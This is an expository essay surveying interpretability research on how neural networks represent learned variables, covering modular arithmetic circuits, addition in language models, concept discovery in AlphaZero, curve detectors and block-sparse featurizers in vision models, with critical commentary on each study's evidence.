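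*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the combined account. It proves that for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, paired with its mirror image where the two differ. The neuron keeps only a rank-one part of the representation's matrix, which roughly means that it reads the matrix along one pair of directions. The neurons that Wu and colleagues described have this form. However, the proof assumes an idealised network that squares its activations and trains on the complete table.

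### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

Some frequencies divide the numbers on the clock face into exact cosets, which are groups that share the same angle. At frequency 4, each step is 120°, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land on the same point, and the angle gives only the remainder after division by 3. At frequency 3, each step is 90°, so 2, 6 and 10 coincide. The only number in both groups is 2, so the two angles together identify it. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if two numbers have no common factor, the remainders after dividing by each of them determine the remainder after dividing by their product.

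A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful exact cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. In its account, each neuron fires on an approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that the approximate cosets at different frequencies have in common. The paper describes clocks, pizzas and exact coset circuits as different ways of carrying out this one algorithm.

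They studied many networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the inputs to neurons with fitted waves, many of the networks still answered every question correctly. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the account predicts. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets, alongside others that did not, and the neurons behaved similarly in both cases. They then relaxed the account to cover both. The relaxed version fits far more networks but is harder to refute, because any wave is high on some stretch of its circle. The extension to every group is a conjecture.

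For modular addition, these accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Saying that neurons at several frequencies point to the same number is a coarser way of saying that the cosines all peak there. The accounts differ on two points. One is whether attention or the neurons add the angles, and later evidence favours the neurons. The other is whether networks that combine shuffles multiply whole matrices, and later evidence is against this. Neither finding suggests that the networks use the quantity an analyst might have looked for at the start.

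### Were the sines surprising?

Some readers replied that there was nothing strange about the sines. The network receives 113 unordered symbols rather than quantities, and all it can learn about them is how they combine. Adding 1 to every number rotates the circle for each frequency by a fixed angle, without mixing it with the other circles. Sines and cosines are essentially the only variables that keep the effects of every such shift separate. On this view, the sines were surprising only because the analysts expected the network to treat the symbols as quantities, with 57 larger than 56.

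The reply is largely right, but the same mathematics applies to ordinary addition of unordered symbols, where a network could plausibly recover the sizes of the numbers and simply add them. The use of angles therefore also depends on the wrap-around. The argument also doesn't predict which frequencies a network will use. In the network without attention, one frequency comes to dominate each neuron during training, and which one depends on the random starting weights.

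Modular multiplication is a good test of the reply, because its natural variables are harder to guess. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used every frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, we can add their exponents, which also happen to be 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is therefore 3³, which is 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into modular addition.

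Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons had most of its activity at a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, 496 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at one frequency, and the embedding used only four frequencies. At one of the four, the wave takes just two values, one for numbers that are squares modulo 113 and one for numbers that are not, a distinction few people would think to probe for. The pattern appeared with about 80% of random starting points. Nguyen found these patterns by examining weights and activations, and did not run interventions like those on the addition network.

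Periodic variables also appear when the inputs are images rather than symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that receives pictures standing for two numbers and produces a picture standing for their sum. The generator also learned waves in one component and products of those waves in the next. Some researchers now build the angles in from the start. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design as one way to train networks to add many numbers with a large modulus.

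### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models mostly need ordinary addition, where the digits wrap around from 9 to 0 but the total does not. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva found that probes recovered numbers much more accurately digit by digit than as single quantities. The probes placed each digit on its own circle, with 36° between neighbouring digits, so that 9 is next to 0. The models' mistakes fit this description, because a wrong answer often had one wrong digit, which can make it off by 100 as easily as by 1.

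Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers by both size and angle. The activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 followed a straight line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. When they replaced a number's activations with the fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. They propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the clock adds angles, but they did not establish exactly how the neurons do this. Language models also represent weekdays and months as points on circles.

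In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and has a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not mention addition, such as a list of citations where the model could work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

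The helix and the two paths come from studies of different models with different methods, but they fit together well. The straight part of the helix gives the rough size, and the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit. On that circle, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 5 is. But a feature for one pair of digits looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a rotation, so the two studies' accounts of how a model gets from the digits to the answer may conflict.

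When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. A researcher who chose variables to probe for based on Claude's explanation would have started by looking for a carried 1.

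## Chess: concepts in AlphaZero that players had not named

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search ranks highest and the results of the games.

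Unlike modular addition, good chess has no complete theory. But players have been naming chess concepts for centuries, so researchers can look for those concepts in AlphaZero and then test whether it has learned any others.

### Probing for ideas that players know

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for many human chess concepts. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote another 116 themselves. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

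McGrath and colleagues found many of the concepts they looked for. Probes could detect whether the player to move could capture the enemy queen, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. In the longer version of the paper (McGrath et al., 2021), probes from layer 10 on explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score. Most of these probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training had produced representations relevant to the concepts. Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero did not have to learn the distinction between "mine" and "yours", because its designers always present the board from the perspective of the player to move.

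In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues think this happened because the two programs search differently. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces to its end, so its scoring formula can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. If they are right, the network had learned a slightly different variable from the one the researchers chose, and the probe's high average accuracy had hidden the difference.

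This kind of search cannot find a concept that is missing from the list. For most concepts, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off or fell, which the researchers took as a sign that their list mainly covered the earlier part of the network. They also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. One pattern in layer 3 corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

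### What a weaker probe shows

In another chess network, probes for human concepts lose accuracy in the deeper layers even more clearly. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays as well as a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) without any search. They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot easily chase a knight away). In layers 2 to 5, their best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time for the clearer concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

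In AlphaZero, the accuracy of linear probes for threats and for imbalances in material (the pieces each side has left) peaked in early layers and then dropped sharply. This drop alone does not show that the network replaced these concepts with ones players had not named. McGrath and colleagues offered two other explanations. The network may no longer need the concepts, since layers near the output need only what helps to choose a move, or it may keep the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe for checkmate threats kept improving throughout the network, so not every human concept becomes harder to detect in later layers.

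The probe may also be at fault. Lomasov's team tried a small neural network that read the activations for the whole input sequence, so it had at least as much information as their two simpler probes. On ordinary chess it was right only 57% to 67% of the time, compared with 71% to 86% for the others, most likely because there were too few labelled positions to train it. The probes used on AlphaZero had a different limitation. Their training penalised large weights and left most weights at zero, so a probe might cover only the squares where players most often lose their queens, even if the network represents the threat on every square.

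Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little use. On 240 positions labelled by experts, probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, least for control of the centre and most for knight outposts. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 10% to 20%, which is more than its table supports. The researchers infer that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts. This may be partly true, since the model also plays much worse at Chess960. But as with the rectangles, a probe can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the model represents the concept equally well in both games.

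Low scores for familiar concepts therefore fit almost any account of what the deeper layers contain. To get evidence for an unfamiliar concept, researchers have to find one and test it.

### Extracting a concept from the search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that chess players had not named. They started with two late versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard rating system. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 61% of the points. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves, because the right move in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late.

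For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with worse lines that it had considered. Suppose z⁺ₜ is the vector of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the vector after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the vectors that meet this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually has mostly zero entries. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector containing only zeros satisfies it as written.) The vector is meant to represent whatever the chosen line has more of. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

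Suppose there are three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) separates the two lines, scoring them 5 and 1, but so does (0, 0, −1), which scores them −1 and −4. To narrow the choice of vector, Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branched off at later moves. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

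A layer of AlphaZero has up to 16,384 activations, so when there are only a few lines of play, some vector will nearly always separate the good lines from the bad. Finding such a vector is therefore weak evidence that it represents a concept, and most of the evidence has to come from the researchers' next steps.

### Can another network learn it?

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they require that someone else can learn and use it. For each vector, they collected other positions in which the vector separated the chosen line from a worse one. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that agreed with the final network about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

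Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of positions for one concept, a student agreed with the final network as often as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The surviving vectors are evidently useful for finding instructive positions.

It is less clear whether the students learned one specific concept. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions, so part of what they learned was general. The students were also weak players. The published learning curves are for a copy taken after 16,000 training steps. In the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues, a copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against one from 16,000, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik thought that the weaker copy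 had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. Such a student has much to learn besides an advanced concept. Since it sees only positions and moves, its progress cannot show that AlphaZero itself uses the vector.

### Is it absent from human games?

The second filter was for novelty, and it began with a comparison of ranks. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and compared the ranks of the resulting activations:

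| Place in the network | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into a part that chooses moves and a part that evaluates the position. Layer 23 is in the part that chooses moves. In both layers, AlphaZero's games took up a few hundred more directions than human games did. The input showed no such difference, so the extra directions do not seem to come from greater variety in the raw positions. Schut and colleagues took this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and looked for new concepts in these two layers.

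The rank comparison doesn't show whether any particular vector is novel, so the researchers also gave each one a novelty score. They rebuilt the vector as closely as possible from k directions taken from human games, did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's games, and subtracted the second error from the first. For example, suppose the vector is (1, 2, 2), the human directions are the first two axes, and AlphaZero's are the last two. The human directions can't reproduce the final 2, which gives a squared error of 4. AlphaZero's can't reproduce the 1, which gives an error of 1, so the score is 3. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

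The label "human" is slightly misleading, because both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's activations and only the games differ. The score therefore depends on which positions occur in human play, not on what the players understand. An idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely has a chance to use could count as new. Conversely, if grandmasters often reach positions where an idea applies but never notice it, AlphaZero's activations for their games may still contain the idea, and the filter would discard it as familiar.

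The procedure also relies on the linear representation hypothesis. A concept stored along a curve, as numbers are in the modular addition networks, might come out as several vectors or not at all. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed nonlinear concepts.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and no two players had the same concepts. The players first solved the puzzles on their own, then studied them with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

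| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The last score comes from the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The 2025 paper lists it as 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but the improvement that paper reports matches 44%.

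Every player improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Performance rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. For changes in these directions that average 0.85, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than about seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but four puzzles per concept are too few to tell which concepts the players learned.

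The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the second test. The players may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong and that they should look for something stranger. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for hidden ideas anyway, which is reasonable but hard to reconcile with a first score of 0 out of 12. The second test may also have had easier puzzles, since puzzles were assigned to the tests at random.

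The researchers scored players' answers to the puzzles by comparing them with AlphaZero's. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, finding the right move for the wrong reason counted as a mistake, so guessing was unlikely to help much. But AlphaZero's choice is not always the only good one. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks strongly preferred one reply to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, and the other two strongly preferred another. Many players consider the two replies equally good. The puzzles should be less ambiguous, because the researchers compared lines that AlphaZero's search rated differently. Even so, a higher score shows that a player had learned to predict AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing better chess.

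Schut and colleagues call the study a preliminary proof of concept. It shows that elite players could learn from positions that a computer had selected without human labels, but it doesn't establish that they learned the concept behind each vector.

### A detour and a sacrifice

One concept the researchers describe involves a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

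The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, though this benefit is not immediately obvious. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White wins nothing back immediately but still has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move and can later sacrifice a pawn near White's own king.

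The grandmaster who studied these puzzles called one of the ideas useful but "not natural", and improved from zero to two correct out of four. The researchers wrote the description of the concept themselves, because their method produces only a vector and a set of positions. They admit it is not immediately clear what exactly the examples have in common.

### New concepts or new priorities

Players already have names for every part of this plan: provoking a weakness, exposing a king and sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster was surprised by how AlphaZero combined them and how little weight it gave to keeping the queen. Schut and colleagues mapped how the concept related to known ones and found links to Stockfish's measure of space and to the recapture of pieces.

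They suggest that much of the difference between AlphaZero and human players lies in these priorities. Players learn early which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero learned its own associations between them. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also trained to play as well as possible against an equal, whereas people often choose moves that will be difficult for a particular opponent. The paper uses "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with what they already know, so the paper's main claim does not depend on which of these AlphaZero has.

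Schut and colleagues also warn that any description will make a concept sound familiar, because the available words refer to existing ideas, and a truly new concept might need a new word. A concept may therefore be new even if someone can paraphrase it. But this is not evidence that the concepts are new, and the example they describe in most detail fits the explanation in terms of priorities well.

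A new combination of known ideas could still be a learned variable. A plank's second moment of area, for example, combines only width and thickness but is useful in its own right. AlphaZero might compute one quantity for whether a position is ready for this kind of sacrifice, or it might evaluate king safety, space and material separately each time. Researchers could test this by steering with the concept's vector and checking whether the network becomes more likely to choose such plans. If steering with a mixture of the vectors for king safety, space and material had the same effect, there would be little reason to treat the concept as a separate variable.

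## Vision: curve orientation and features that fire away from the object

In AlphaZero, it was hard to tell whether a concept was one variable or a new combination of several. Image networks raise a similar problem. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers described one network's representation of curves first as ten separate neurons, then as a larger set of SAE features, and finally as a single continuous space.

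The network is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images, into categories such as breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same neurons at every position in the image.

### Ten neurons for curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect. Orientation covers the full 360°, because an arch rotated by 180° becomes a bowl. The training labels gave only categories, so the network developed these neurons without any labels for curves.

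Some of the artificial curves the researchers drew raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched the strong activations well. The neuron also responded to some images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, and many of these contained faint curves that a person could easily miss.

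The ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on part of the same layer. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

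The SAE also split one double curve neuron into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on active entries, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, so the third was probably a fault of the SAE. The work suggests that the network represents more orientations than is apparent from its individual neurons, though it relies on examples and Gorton calls it a very early report.

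### Why an SAE cuts a circle into slices

The number of curve features also depends on the SAE. Suppose a network represents an orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Each entry of an SAE stands for one direction, and in most designs it cannot be negative. Four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to rebuild every point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. Alternatively, the SAE can spread many directions around the circle and activate only the nearest one. With n directions, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/n) of the point's squared length:

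| Directions around the circle | Largest error with one active |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 16 | 4% |
| 36 | 0.8% |

Training limits how many entries are active at once but does not penalize inactive directions. With a large dictionary, the SAE can therefore use one fewer active entry by dividing the circle into slices, with very little loss of accuracy. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that this slicing is the predictable result of fitting separate directions to a curved feature, and that it explains Gorton's curve detectors.

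In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions can rebuild all of it. It shatters the manifold if different directions cover different regions with almost no overlap. In the third outcome, dilution, many redundant directions overlap and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

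They built artificial activations by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active entries, shattered them with fewer and diluted them with more. The SAEs they trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B mostly diluted manifolds, and rebuilding a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions.

The geometry is spread over the whole group of features, so no single feature shows it. Steering with one feature can push the activations off the manifold instead of along it. Researchers can try to reassemble the group by looking at when its features fire. Directions that capture a manifold fire together, while the slices of a shattered one almost never do. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some known manifolds this way, but they call it a workaround because features with mixed roles blur the pattern.

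### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers avoid the problem by counting active blocks of numbers during training instead of individual active numbers. They work like SAEs, except that the encoder's numbers are grouped into blocks of, say, three or 16, each with its own small set of directions. The method calculates the length of each block's vector, keeps the k longest and sets the others to zero. The numbers in an active block can take any value, including negative ones, and the block still counts only once toward k.

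A block's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its position indicates which version of the feature it is. For example, a two-dimensional block for orientation might be (0.87, 0.50) for a curve at 30° and (−0.94, −0.34) for one at 200°. Both vectors have length 1, so the block is equally active for both curves.

On artificial data made from known manifolds, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE. Fel and colleagues generated these data using the same assumptions that their method makes, so the method should do well on them.

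In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) confirmed the advantage on their own artificial data, where blocks recovered 77% of manifolds well and an SAE recovered 36%. Regrouping the SAE's features afterwards raised its score to as much as 65%. But blocks also split some manifolds, usually into two parts, and changing the number of blocks did not help. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the blocks' score to 90%. In two real vision models, most features were still split over several blocks, so one block does not always correspond to one learned variable. The researchers had to remove several blocks at once to see an effect.

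### Orientation as a loop with harmonics

In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for curves at every orientation. They rotated an artificial curve through 360° and recorded the block's contribution to the activations, which traced a closed loop. They then split the loop into harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. As the curve turns once, the first harmonic goes around a circle once, the second twice and the third three times, like the circles at different frequencies in the modular addition networks. The second harmonic has the same value after the curve turns by 180°.

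A sum of enough harmonics can describe any loop, even one made of noise. As a check, the researchers kept the first harmonic, replaced everything else with noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The percentages are shares of the variance:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
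| Part recovered by the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher harmonics therefore come from the network, and the block even understates them.

However, the check does not show that the network computes with harmonics instead of with separate detectors. A row of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would produce higher harmonics too. Conversely, we can build such a neuron by adding up the first three harmonics in their measured proportions:

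0.77 cos θ + 0.43 cos 2θ + 0.35 cos 3θ.

This sum peaks at 0°, falls to half its peak by about 33° and is negative from about 55° onwards. The first harmonic alone would fall to half its peak only at 60°. The ten neurons and the harmonics therefore largely describe the same information in different variables.

Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of SAE features an artifact of the method. This is convincing for SAE features but less so for InceptionV1's neurons, because the network itself applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately.

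The second harmonic may explain why some neurons respond again 180° from their preferred orientation. A neuron that weights this harmonic much more heavily than the first and third has a second, weaker peak there. Cammarata and colleagues had seen such "echoes" in the two layers before 3b, but not in 3b. Their absence there fits the sum above, which is well below zero at 180°.

Fel and colleagues instead apply the explanation to families of neurons that repeat every 180°, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. But the examples in that paper seem to be edge and line detectors, and a line looks the same after half a turn anyway. Researchers could test the explanation by taking neurons that have echoes and tracing their weights back to the second harmonic.

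### How many dimensions does a feature need?

Fel and colleagues also applied their method to DINOv3, a newer vision model trained on unlabeled images. The model divides an image into small patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each. They asked how large the blocks should be and how much of each block the model's activations fill.

For the first question, the researchers calculated how many bits it takes to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because there are fewer blocks than directions to choose from. If six of 300 directions are active, stating which six takes about 40 bits. If the same directions form 100 blocks of three and two blocks are active, stating which two takes about 12. But larger blocks need more bits to specify the position inside each one, so the best size is a compromise. The best size was two to four dimensions for the version of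 the method used on the curves, and one to three for another version. A block with one dimension is much like an ordinary SAE direction. The differences near the best size were small, and the researchers trust only the general trend.

For the second question, they used the stable rank, which is 1 if a block varies along one direction and equals the block's size if it varies equally along all of them. Its average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. But the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. They also measured the effective rank, which showed two of the three versions using roughly ten of the 16 dimensions. A typical block therefore seems to have a few dominant directions and several weaker ones.

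In the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, members of the team conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. The average number of dimensions per feature does not establish this, since a minority of features with many dimensions could raise it. A feature can also take up more dimensions than the number of quantities it represents. Orientation, for example, is a single number, but its first three harmonics take up six dimensions.

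Some DINOv3 blocks follow physical properties of a scene. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them, and searched for blocks whose activity varied with the light. One block's activity followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another's followed the shadows. Both blocks responded in the same way to a rabbit, a cow and a teapot.

The evidence for curves and lighting is correlational, but Fel and colleagues intervened in an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. When they moved the activations to different positions within a "pretzel" block, the generator drew pretzels with different shapes.

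### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Some features in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, are hard to interpret because they are active in an unexpected place. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on this model, with about eight active per token. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the results of linear probes trained for three tasks.

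The tasks mostly relied on different features. To divide an image into objects, the probes used features that fire along the objects' edges. To estimate distance, they used features that respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Classification used a wider range of features. For many ImageNet classes, the most important ones included a feature that fires across much of the image but not on the object itself. The researchers call features of this kind "Elsewhere" features.

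Such a feature looks like a background detector, but a background detector would keep firing if the object were absent. When the researchers masked the object, the feature disappeared from the rest of the image as well. For a class such as "rabbit", its behaviour is roughly

Elsewhere = (a rabbit is in the image) and not (this patch shows the rabbit).

A patch of grass can carry this information because attention heads bring in information from other patches.

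Fel and colleagues interpret the feature as a learned negation, meaning that the object exists but is not at this location. They also offer another reading, that the surrounding patches hold part of the evidence that the object is present. The masking test is consistent with both, since either kind of feature would stop firing when the rabbit is masked.

If the second reading is right, we still need to explain why the feature doesn't fire on the rabbit. The SAE limits how many features can be active on each patch, so features for ears and fur may take up all the slots on patches that show the rabbit. Training SAEs with higher limits would help check this. Another test would be to add the feature's direction to the activations for those patches. If the feature means "not here", a probe that locates rabbits should then give those patches lower scores.

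On either reading, a heat map of the feature is misleading. Heat maps colour the parts of an image where a feature is active or contributes most to the output, and people usually assume that the feature describes what is in those places. Here, the map would highlight the grass, so a viewer might conclude that the classifier recognised rabbits by their surroundings, although the feature depends on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend combining such maps with tests that change the image.

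A researcher who labelled each patch as "rabbit" or "not rabbit" could also overlook the feature. It does not fire on the rabbit or in images without one, so it does not separate the two labels.

### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis, but several of their findings did not fit its usual form, in which each token is a sum of a few nearly independent directions. Many SAE directions were more similar to one another than random directions would be. Some came in opposite pairs, which suggests that each pair represents two ends of one scale. A few features that represent position were active almost everywhere. The tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed position information.

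They propose instead that a token is a sum of several mixtures. For example, it might be near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. If the landmarks in group h are the vectors p_h1, p_h2, …, the token is

x = Σₕ (α_h1 p_h1 + α_h2 p_h2 + …),

where the weights α in each group are never negative and add up to 1. Each group's possible mixtures fill a region with the landmarks at its corners. The set of all sums of one point from each region is called a Minkowski sum, so the researchers call their proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

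Suppose one group has landmarks at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another has landmarks at (0, 0) and (0, 1). A token halfway along the first group and a quarter of the way along the second is at (1, 0.25), and all possible tokens fill a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. In the landmark account, positions outside this rectangle are not meaningful tokens, whereas with ordinary directions, moving further right would always mean more of the same feature, without limit. Steering should therefore move a token towards a landmark and stop there. Moving closer to one landmark also means moving away from others in the same group.

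The best argument for the hypothesis is the way attention works, though this only makes the hypothesis plausible and doesn't establish it. Each attention head calculates a weighted average of vectors from the image's tokens, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The model then adds the results from all the heads, which gives the kind of sum in the formula. But the vectors that a head averages change with every image, while the hypothesis requires landmarks such as "rabbit" to stay the same across images. Other parts of the network also contribute to each token.

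The other evidence is indirect. The researchers required every SAE direction to be an average of real activations, which makes the directions more stable between training runs but may also make them more similar to one another. The smooth clouds are better evidence because they come from the tokens themselves, though they would also be consistent with a sum of curved manifolds like those in *Structuring Sparsity*.

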